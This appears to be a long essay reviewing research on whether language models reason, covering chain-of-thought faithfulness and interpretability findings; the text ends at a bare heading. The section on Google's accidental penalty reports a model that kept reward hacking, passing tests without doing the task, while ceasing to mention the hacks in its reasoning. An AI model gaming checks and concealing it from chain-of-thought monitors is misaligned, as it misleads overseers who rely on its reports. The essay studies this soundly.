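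A problem can also be hard for reasons other than its length. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, gave models facts about how regions on a map are related, together with a table of rules for combining them. If region A touches B from outside and B partly overlaps C, then A may be apart from C, touch it, overlap it or lie inside it. One chain of facts may therefore leave several possibilities, and the model has to use other chains to rule out all but one.

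OpenAI's o3-mini got 90% of these problems right when there was a single chain of nine facts. It got 48% with two chains of the same length and 30% with three; guessing would give 12.5%. It could follow one long chain but had trouble combining several. The 90% may overstate its ability, because in some chains every fact but one says that two regions are identical, which makes the remaining fact the answer. The relations appeared as code numbers, so o3-mini could not have relied much on familiar wording. These results fit a model that applies rules to unfamiliar symbols, but only a few at a time. Khalid and colleagues tried each combination on just 50 problems.

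Developers have since replaced all the models used in these tests. Bubeck, who blamed the Apple results on a quirk in obsolete models, told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, and that it would be interesting to repeat the tests. He gave no figures, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published results on the four puzzles for those models. His claim is believable, because a version of GPT-5 had already carried out more than 2,100 steps of a simpler task in Sinha and colleagues' tests, about twice the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs.

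Kambhampati accepts that newer models get further, but doubts that this settles anything. He thinks each model has an "inference horizon", the maximum number of steps its training has prepared it to follow, and that newer training has extended this horizon, usually without teaching the model the algorithm. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose group published results similar to Apple's, told the magazine that he wants a model to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

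A retest could distinguish Kambhampati's view from Bubeck's if it recorded when each model made its first mistake as well as its score. A model that has learned the algorithm should make its first mistake after about the same number of moves with twelve discs as with ten, and its errors should be no more common beyond the lengths in its training data. A model with a horizon should be accurate up to some length and then fail abruptly, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

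## Whether the written steps produce the answer

In the cipher tests, GPT-4 often gave the right word even though the letters in its chain of thought spelled something else. Critics such as Kambhampati take such mismatches as a reason not to call the steps reasoning. How much a mismatch proves depends on which of three properties the chain lacks: being valid, being faithful to the model's computation, and causing the answer. A chain can have any one of these without the other two.

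### Validity, faithfulness and causation

A chain of thought is valid if each step follows from the question and the steps before it. It is faithful to the computation if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. (Shanahan uses "faithful to logic" to describe the process that produces an argument, not the accuracy of a report.) A chain causes the answer if the model would have answered differently, or less reliably, with a different chain or no chain.

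Take the question about Ana, who has 4 boxes of 3 pencils and 2 loose pencils.

| What happens | Valid | Faithful | Causes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives away the answer, 14. The model writes "4 × 3 = 12, and 12 + 2 = 14", then copies 14 from the prompt. | Yes | No | No |
| The network settles on 18 by guesswork before it writes anything. The model then writes "I am guessing 18, which looks like a typical answer". | No | Yes | No |
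| The model has learned a code in which weekdays stand for numbers. It writes "Monday was dry, so Friday will be wet", reads 12 back from the code and answers 14. | No | No | Yes |

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built real versions of the first and third cases. They trained an open 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 5,000 worked examples for each of three tasks. In one version, every question ended with the right answer, so the chain could not help the model find it. In another, the chains used a fixed code for numerals and key words.

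A reader or a proof checker can judge validity from the text alone. To test causation, researchers change the text and see whether the answer changes. Faithfulness is the hardest to test because it requires independent knowledge of what the network computed. When the answer does not depend on the written steps, researchers often infer that the chain is unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe how the model got its answer. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the network could have carried out the same steps internally before writing them down.

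### Invalid examples in the prompt

In an early experiment, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*) rewrote worked examples from Wei and colleagues' prompts so that the steps no longer supported the answers. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The original steps add 32 and 42, then subtract 35 to get 39. The rewritten steps subtract 32 from 42, add 35 to get 45, and subtract a 6 that appears nowhere in the problem, which also gives 39.

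On 800 GSM8K problems, text-davinci-002 scored 48.5% with the valid examples, 39.5% with the invalid ones and 15.4% with examples that had no steps. Invalid steps therefore kept nearly three-quarters of the gain from valid steps. Scrambling the order of the steps' parts lowered the score to 23.1%, and using steps unrelated to the question lowered it to 11.0%, which is worse than with no steps.

This experiment altered only the examples in the prompt, and the model still wrote its own chain for each new problem. When its answer was right, that chain was almost always valid, whereas a simple pattern-completer might have copied the bad reasoning in the examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to solve such problems in training, and that the examples mainly showed it what kind of text to write. That seems the best reading, but it leaves open whether the model's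 own steps produced its answers.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University changed the steps in the training data instead. They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes, to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each route, the training text gave a trace of A*, a standard search program. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The trace records each cell that A* adds to the list and each cell it finishes with, so an ordinary program can check every line.

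For other networks, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes. Each maze still came with a correct route, but the trace before the route described a search through a different maze.

On new mazes without loops, a network trained on routes alone found a correct route 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the network trained with matching traces and 83.3% for the one trained with swapped traces. On mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops, networks trained on such mazes found a correct route 56.2% of the time with matching traces and 89.1% with swapped ones. The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace before a correct route.

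Reinforcement learning widened the gap between route accuracy and trace validity. It raised the accuracy of the swapped network for loop-free mazes from 83.3% to 99.5%, but the network still produced no valid traces. For random-wall mazes, it raised the matching network's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

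These results show that steps can help a network even when their content has nothing to do with the problem, at least if the network was trained on such steps. The reason is less clear. A trace gives the network thousands of extra positions at which to compute, as rows of dots did in the filler-token experiments. Training on traces may also teach a network general facts about grids, such as which cells are neighbours, which would help even if it wrote no trace at test time. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the network mainly needs a consistent pattern to fit. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped a small share of the traces and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them, which supports this explanation.

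The networks with matching traces look more as if they reason. On loop-free mazes, 97.7% of the correct routes came with a fully valid trace. In a separate test, this share fell to 51.8% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, and Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the algorithm's style but not how it works. But a single wrong line makes a whole trace invalid. If each line takes five tokens, a trace of 4,250 tokens has 850 lines, and one error in every 1,300 lines would leave only 52% of traces fully valid. An error rate that low suggests a mostly sound procedure with occasional slips, but it doesn't explain why the network found correct routes for only 16.2% of these mazes.

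### Steps with little effect on the answer

Large models write their chains in ordinary language, so no program can check them line by line. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much each step affects the answer in eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

To score a step's effect on the answer, researchers in one study cut the chain off just after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full chain. They then shift the numbers in the step by small random amounts and record the probability again. Altering the step may not change the probability if the model can redo the step from earlier ones, so they repeat the comparison with the earlier steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes in probability.

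Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers above a correct check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

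The score measures only how a step affects an answer given immediately. Early in a long solution, the model may be unable to answer yet, whatever the step contains, so the step scores close to zero even if every later line depends on it. This may be one reason later steps scored higher on average.

Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, and it performed almost as well as before. Deleting the highest-scoring steps hurt its performance far more. The experiment only partly answers the objection, because the remaining steps still contained results the model had derived using the deleted ones.

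A training experiment gives better evidence, because the model had to write the shorter chains itself. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right. So about a third of its usual text was unnecessary on these problems, less than the share of decorative steps might suggest.

### The point at which the answer settles

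Altering a step can confuse a model, so Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, shortened the chains without rewording them. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, forced the model to answer, and recorded its confidence. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. The jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest in the same chain. Scalena and colleagues call this sentence the commitment boundary. Depending on the task, it came 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's chains, but often only 13–23% of the way through those of Google's gemma-4-26B. The models then kept writing, often expressing doubt and rechecking their work, but the answer stayed the same.

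Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. Another explanation is that the model checked its work and found nothing wrong. Such a check leaves the answer unchanged, but it would have mattered if the answer had been wrong. The method also tends to leave out checks that do change the answer, because the jump to the final answer then comes at the check or after it, so the check no longer counts as later text.

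To find out whether a check is genuine, researchers have to plant an error before it and see whether the model recovers. When Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers above a check, the model recovered in some cases but not in others.

The later text also has some effect on the answer. Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers after the boundary by up to 5 in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to a set of hard competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of those numbers, but in only 72% when they changed half.

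Before the boundary, many chains passed through one or more wrong answers that had high model confidence but were later replaced. On one set of mathematics problems, such chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Separate chains for the same problem also tended to pass through the same wrong answers, which suggests that these answers came from the problem rather than from random noise.

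### Chains with their words out of order

If a chain works as an argument, its order should matter. Wang and Wei (2026) tested this in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* with models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One model wrote a complete chain for each question. The researchers then shuffled the chain in various ways and had a model, sometimes the one that wrote it, answer the question from the shuffled version.

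In one condition, they cut the chain into three-word pieces and shuffled them. "Four boxes of / three pencils make / twelve pencils altogether" might become "twelve pencils altogether / four boxes of / three pencils make". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of their eight model pairings, on multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and on hard mathematics problems (MATH-Hard).

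| Chain given to the model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Three-word pieces shuffled | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Intact | 84.2 | 72.3 |

Wang and Wei conclude that a finished chain helps mainly through the words it contains and the short combinations in which they occur, an effect they call local co-occurrence activation. They ruled out several simpler explanations. Deleting sentences that stated the final answer made little or no difference, so the models were not just copying it. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the topic alone was not enough. The models needed much longer intact pieces when the question was shuffled than when the chain was, so they were not simply good at reading scrambled text.

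However, a finished chain already contains the results of the work. A model that reads "12 + 2 = 14" before "4 × 3 = 12" can still use the 14, and a person could also pick the right answer from shuffled sentences. But a model writing "12 + 2 = 14" has to get the 12 from somewhere. The order of the steps can therefore matter a great deal while the model is writing them and very little once they are complete. Wang and Wei's result shows that a model's ability to use a chain is poor evidence that it follows the argument in it. Because they deliberately set aside how chains are written and study only finished text, the result does not show that models produce chains by association.

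### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also make a model's written reasoning differ from what it does. Models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not work otherwise. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning.

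Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. By the end, terms related to hacking were 61% less frequent, while features of solutions associated with hacking were 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the written thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

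Suppose the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On these figures, the penalty did little to reduce mentioned hacks, and most of the change was an increase in unmentioned ones.

The case is useful because the model could still find shortcuts through tests after it stopped describing them. Finding a shortcut takes some work, and the model did that work without writing it in the chain. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

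### Tasks that depend on the chain

On other tasks, models do badly without a chain. Liu and colleagues chose three tasks on which Qwen3-4B, a small model, got less than 20% right without a chain and more than 90% right with one. The tasks included arithmetic with calendar dates and finding the largest island on a grid. Because the researchers chose the tasks for this gap, the figures do not show how common such tasks are.

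Liu and colleagues measure how much a model needs its chain by comparing two probabilities of the same answer: p, after the chain, and p₀, when an instruction tells the model not to think. The measure is

necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)

Necessity is 0 when the chain makes no difference and approaches 1 when the answer is very unlikely without it. If p is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1, necessity is about 0.91. A companion measure, substantivity, uses the same formula but replaces the chain with one of equal length from an unrelated task. A model that used its chain only as extra room to compute should score high on necessity and close to 0 on substantivity.

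The same kind of model can need its steps for one task but not for another. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, to carry out intermediate steps as internal numbers instead of words. Removing these steps from one version lowered its score on GSM8K from 35.7% to 7.7%, but barely changed its score on a task that involved following links through a network of concepts (98.0% to 97.8%). A model that doesn't need its steps on an easy benchmark may therefore still need them on harder problems.

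Editing the steps can also change the answer. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in only 61% of runs when Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers before the commitment boundary, and in 27% when they changed half. They had selected chains that made a large difference, leaving out cases in which the model was right without a chain. They also removed the later text in this condition, so the model could not use it to correct the changed numbers. Even so, the numbers before the boundary clearly helped to produce the answer.

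The logical account requires the new answer to follow from the altered step, but Scalena and colleagues counted any change in the answer. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples comes closer to meeting this requirement. They altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model followed the check to the right answer. The cipher results also fit the logical account. With improbable strings at a shift of 4, GPT-4 almost never recovered from wrong letters, as we would expect if it was taking its answer from them.

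### What an unfaithful chain shows

Kambhampati and colleagues are right that nobody should read a chain as a record of the model's reasoning without further evidence. The swapped traces, the ignored checks and the silent hacks all count against reading it that way. But the model may still have reasoned, even if the chain doesn't show how. A mathematician may see why a result is true and later write a proof that takes a different route. The mathematician still drew inferences, though the proof is a poor record of them.

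A model could make its inferences in the written steps, inside the network, or partly in each. Evidence that the steps had no effect rules out only the first possibility. If gemma-4-26B settles on an answer after a fifth of its chain, it may have solved the problem quickly or recalled a similar one, and the unused text that follows fits both explanations equally well. The weekday code shows that a model can also need a chain that is not an argument.

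The swapped network solved 99.5% of loop-free mazes, but its text described searches that did not fit the maze, so it must have found the routes by some internal process. Its results on other kinds of maze give evidence about what that process was. It solved only 14.4% of cave-like mazes with open chambers and 0.4% of mazes with randomly placed walls, which suggests that it had learned something specific to mazes without loops rather than a general search. The network trained on matching traces solved no mazes of these other two kinds, although nearly all its correct routes through loop-free mazes came with a valid trace.

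## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers have to examine the internal numbers of a network, such as the maze solver trained on swapped traces, to find out how it reaches its answers. Shanahan's test for faithfulness to logic also requires this, because the network must have a mechanism whose causal steps match those of the inference. Researchers have since found several candidates for such a mechanism, mostly in small networks or on simple tasks. They have also found networks that reach correct answers in quite different ways.

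### Testing for an intermediate conclusion

A person can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model that writes "Austin" may also have used Texas as an intermediate step, although the word isn't in the prompt. Or it may have learned a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" during training.

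A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for every token in its text, and each layer updates these lists. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, while neurons work on one list at a time. If the network uses Texas as an intermediate step, something in these numbers should represent Texas. For Millière and Buckner, this requires that the numbers carry the information and that the network use it. Researchers usually test the first condition by training a probe, a simple classifier, to read the information from the numbers. They test the second by changing the numbers and checking whether the output changes to match.

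Passing only the first test can be badly misleading. Other researchers had reported that GPT-2 models trained to represent intermediate steps as internal numbers seemed to search a network of concepts, keeping several candidate paths and gradually narrowing them to the right one. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that lacked the feedback loop supposed to produce it. Removing the internal steps had also barely changed the original model's score on this task.

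In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on the Dallas question, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which each respond to one recognisable concept. In the substitute, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make the word "Austin" more likely. The researchers then changed the corresponding numbers in Claude itself.

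| Change inside the network | Claude's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | The capital of another state |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

For the last change, they took the California features from the same question about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento", as the two-step argument requires. A direct link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced this answer, because the prompt still said "Dallas". Suppressing "Dallas" also weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, as we would expect if the two sets of features were separate inputs to the second step.

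However, both premises came from the model's memory. The experiment shows that Claude combined two stored facts rather than just recalling one, but it doesn't show that Claude would draw the same kind of conclusion about squirgles.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar intermediate state in a medical example. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and allowed Claude to ask about one more symptom. Claude chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. Features for pre-eclampsia were active, although the prompt did not name it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude became most likely to ask about reduced appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder, the other diagnosis whose features had been active. This is evidence against Floridi and colleagues' claim that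 models have no process resembling inference to an explanation. In a different case, about possible heart failure, Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had compared the diagnoses at all.

### A network that searches a tree backwards

Researchers can explain a small network much more completely. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees. A tree here is a set of numbered points joined by one-way links that branch out from a starting point. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order, then gives a goal and the starting point, and the network has to write the path between them.

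Suppose the links are 1→4, 1→7, 4→2, 4→9, 7→3 and 9→5, and the network has to find the path from 1 to 5. At 1 it must choose between 4 and 7, and neither link shows which branch leads to 5. Working backwards from 5 avoids this choice, because no point has more than one parent. The parent of 5 is 9, the parent of 9 is 4, and the parent of 4 is 1, so the first move must be to 4.

The network had learned to do this. Its first layer attaches the name of each point's parent to that point. In each later layer, an attention head looks up the current point's parent and copies it to the position where the network will make its prediction. Five such layers let the network climb five links before it writes its first token. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 points each, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

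To check this explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for a different tree. If the output of the head in the third layer carries only which point lies two links above the goal, then its output for any other tree with the same point in that position should work just as well. In the example, that point is 4. The network kept close to 100% of its performance under these replacements on paths of up to five links. This test is stricter than the Dallas swap because it also checks that the head passes on nothing else the network needs.

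For longer paths, the network climbs from several points at once and stores the partial paths at the positions of tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. It then joins those that overlap. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored paths with ones from another tree, predictions didn't change if the goal was four links away or fewer, but got clearly worse beyond five. As a fallback for hard cases, the network also favours a next point that isn't a dead end. This is a sensible guess when the goal is far away, but it doesn't establish that the goal lies in that direction.

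For chains of up to five links, the network comes very close to what Shanahan asked for, since each layer carries out one step of the argument and passes its result to the next. The number of layers sets this limit, and writing out the steps can remove it. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that climbs a tree of any height by writing down one node at a time.

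Brinkmann and colleagues warn that their result does not show that transformers can reason in general. The task used only trees, and the vocabulary made it easier by giving each point one token for the start of a link and another for the end.

### Symbol-like states in Llama

Yang and colleagues looked inside Llama3-70B, a model trained on ordinary text, for a mechanism that works for any content. Their problems use the same ABA and ABB patterns as Li and Webb's, but with two examples instead of one. The items are random English tokens, so knowing which words usually go together does not help. The model got 95% right.

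Their main swap uses pairs of problems like these, shortened here to one example each:

- "dax fep dax, wug zot" follows ABA, so the next word is "wug".
- "fep dax dax, zot wug" follows ABB, so the next word is also "wug".

In both examples the third word is "dax", but it repeats the first word in one and the second in the other. The researchers copied internal states from the second problem into the first. If a state represents a word's role, the model should now treat "wug zot" as the start of an ABB pattern and continue with "zot". Neither problem has "zot" as its answer, so the model could not get it by carrying over the other problem's answer.

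A fairly small set of attention heads shifted the model's scores towards this new answer. Heads in early layers marked roles, those in middle layers predicted the next role, and those in later layers fetched its word, which matched the three stages the researchers had proposed. Switching off the most important heads for any stage quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while switching off unimportant heads in the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

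This is good evidence that a large model can handle a simple pattern by its form. But Yang and colleagues ran the swaps on only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, and ABA is far simpler than the form of most arguments.

Li and Webb used a similar swap to compare small networks they had trained on different data. Swapping the internal role produced the opposite rule's answer 98% of the time in networks trained on data where any word could play either role, but almost never in networks trained on data where every word had a fixed role. Both kinds of network had near-perfect scores on ordinary test problems, so accuracy alone could not have revealed the difference. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, the swap worked 5% of the time in networks trained on two patterns and 95% of the time in networks trained on ten.

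Some of these networks, when trained with small vocabularies, first solved the problems without symbol-like states and developed such states only long after their accuracy had levelled off. The strong statistical account may therefore describe a network at one point in its training but not later.

### Keeping track of what belongs to what

Most arguments also require variable binding, or keeping track of which property or value belongs to which thing. If Gilfred is a squirgle and Mabel is a tove, a reasoner who mixes them up will draw the wrong conclusion even if it knows the rules perfectly. Binding is especially relevant to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's condition that inference works on structured, sentence-like states.

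Feng and Steinhardt (2023), whose work Millière and Buckner describe, found that language models handle some binding tasks with abstract tags. The network adds the same tag to the numbers that represent a person and those that represent the person's attribute, then later uses the tag to match them. Li and Webb trained small networks on a task like this, where the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". Swapping the tags switched the answer to the other attribute every time when the training data were varied, but only 23% of the time when the whole vocabulary had five tokens.

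Computer programs are a harder case, because one variable can refer to another. If a program sets *a* to 5, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, finding the value of *c* means following the chain back to 5. Millière and Buckner report that Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on such programs and found that it followed the chain by the same procedure whatever the variables and values were. Early in training, it had relied on shallow rules of thumb. Millière and Buckner regard the final mechanism as a clear case of computation that does not depend on content. They leave open whether the mechanism counts as inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, partly because it is unclear whether the network's states have sentence-like parts.

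### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Arithmetic is the best-studied case of a model answering correctly without a single general procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer immediately, and each number was a single token.

The researchers first located the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. They replaced the activity of everything else with its average over many problems, and the remaining parts still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. Most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. For example, one was active in subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to different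 properties, such as the first number being even.

No such rule gives the answer alone, but several together can. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results that end in 8, and a third boosts results from 140 to 165. The only result that all three boost is 158, which is the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The drop was partial because other rules still supported the right answer. They also checked whether the model made mistakes because too few rules applied. Wrongly answered problems had more applicable neurons than correctly answered ones, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

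"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" concludes that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers, but a "bag of heuristics". The models could not be storing one memorised sum per neuron, because there are about 500,000 additions of whole numbers with a result of 1,000 or less and only 3,200 important neurons for addition.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the features showed no sign of this method.

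The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the year of publication came next. The journal has published one volume a year since 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. A narrow rule can therefore apply to very different subjects, as can the table of single-digit sums in Levesque's pamphlet.

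Both studies are evidence against the idea that these models add in columns as people do on paper, but they are weaker evidence against the logical account. If both numbers in a subtraction are even, the result must be even, so a neuron that applies this rule correctly implements a valid inference. However, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that stayed inactive on some of the problems their rule covers, so the model depends on other neurons to compensate.

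Models may also use different mechanisms to choose the right calculation and to carry it out. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes work by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that models solve word problems by first representing the operation they need, such as subtraction, and then computing the result. That representation stayed the same when the researchers reworded the problem. A model could therefore use the structure of a problem to work out what to calculate, then do the calculation with a bag of heuristics.

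Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently, because the column method needs separate digits. Written working also separates the digits, but researchers know less about what happens inside a model that uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) examines how reasoning models compute a carry in one part of their written working and use it in another. According to the paper, no earlier work had established that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm. Another researcher had shown that a probe could detect carries inside a model, but not that the model used them.

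### Direct associations beside the steps

In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct route from Dallas to Austin as well as the one through Texas. Both were active together and supported the same answer. The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much it contributes without intervention. The researchers pushed some features below zero and activated others artificially, and had to intervene more strongly when they replaced Texas with a place that wasn't a US state.

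This complicates Shanahan's test. In a theorem prover, the premises cause the conclusion only through the rule. In Claude, the same conclusion has two causes, and only one of them matches the argument. When both causes lead to the same answer, that answer is right whichever one produced it. They could lead to different answers if the prompt said that Dallas now belonged to California, and a system faithful to logic would then have to follow the premise.

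According to Millière and Buckner, Kim and colleagues (2025) found such a conflict in syllogisms. Language models had a circuit that processed syllogisms regardless of their content, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model could override it when a valid conclusion was hard to believe. This gives defenders of the logical account the independent evidence they need to attribute such errors to interference. It also shows that a model can have a logical mechanism that does not always determine its answer.

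Studdiford and Lupyan examined the neurons of models that had answered their questions about everyday scenes. By changing single words in the scenes, they found that some neurons responded to the structure of a situation and others to its particular content. When they disturbed these neurons, they found that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for making the models' answers resemble people's. However, people often got these questions wrong, so the neurons that make a model answer like a person are not necessarily the ones that make it answer correctly.

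### How much the findings cover

Complete explanations exist only for very small networks. Llama3-70B has about 58,000 times as many parameters as the network that searched trees. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and think that even these captured only a small part of what the model did. They call their examples existence proofs, which seems right. The Dallas swap refutes the claim that a language model never takes an intermediate step internally, but it does not show how often models take one.

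The 96% figure for Llama3-8B's arithmetic covers only one-step problems with small numbers that the model had already answered correctly.

A mechanism found in one network may not carry over to another, even on the same task. Li and Webb's networks marked the roles of words much as Llama does, but used a different operation to apply the pattern to new words. The researchers suspect that training on a greater variety of rules would produce the parts of Llama's mechanism that their networks lack. Symbol-like states still appeared when they removed several features of the transformer design, and even in networks without any attention. This evidence suggests that what a network learns depends more on its data than on its design, so it is risky to extrapolate to models trained on different data.

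A successful swap also does not always show how a network reached the intermediate state. Researchers trained a transformer on the moves of Othello, a board game, and found that its internal numbers represented the board. When they changed one square in this representation, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board, which showed that the network used the representation. Later work, summarised by Millière and Buckner, found that the network computed the state of the board with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb, rather than a single general rule.

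### Whether an approximate rule is a logical one

The heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama represent roles only imperfectly. Their outputs also contain traces of the particular words in the problem, so the researchers call the mechanism an approximate form of symbol processing.

Approximation alone should not disqualify it. The voltages in a computer chip also vary slightly, yet engineers still say that the chip computes "and" and "or". The chip restores each voltage to a clean high or low value at every stage, so small deviations don't add up. A language model does something similar when it writes an intermediate result. Once it has written "12", the next step starts from that token rather than from a state close to 12. A transformer's design does not guarantee such a correction between written tokens.

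*AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines long additions by several leading models of 2025. Between 63% and 92% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from either misaligning the numbers or mishandling a borderline carry, for example by carrying a 1 when the digits added up to only 9. The carrying errors were largely consistent with each borderline case having the same chance of error, independent of the others.

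*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that the network represents the carry as a noisy continuous quantity and then rounds it, which would explain this pattern. A little noise can push a total of 9 over the threshold for carrying, but hardly ever a total of 4. Such errors depend on the digits and not on whether the sum is familiar, so they look like slips in applying a rule.

Unlike errors from a noisy carry, the errors in Kim and colleagues' syllogisms depend on whether the conclusion is believable. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require that an inference result only from the rule, and a noisy carry comes much closer to meeting this condition than a syllogism whose answer changes with its subject. Llama's role-marking heads could fit either case. Yang and colleagues suggest that the traces of particular words in these heads might explain why models reason better about some subjects than others.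 Researchers could test this by removing the traces and checking whether the model's accuracy still varied with the subject.

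## Models trained by reinforcement learning, and their new proofs

Llama3-70B and the small networks whose internals researchers have studied learned mainly by predicting text. Reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so they may no longer represent the distribution of human text.

### Shanahan's reply on fine-tuning

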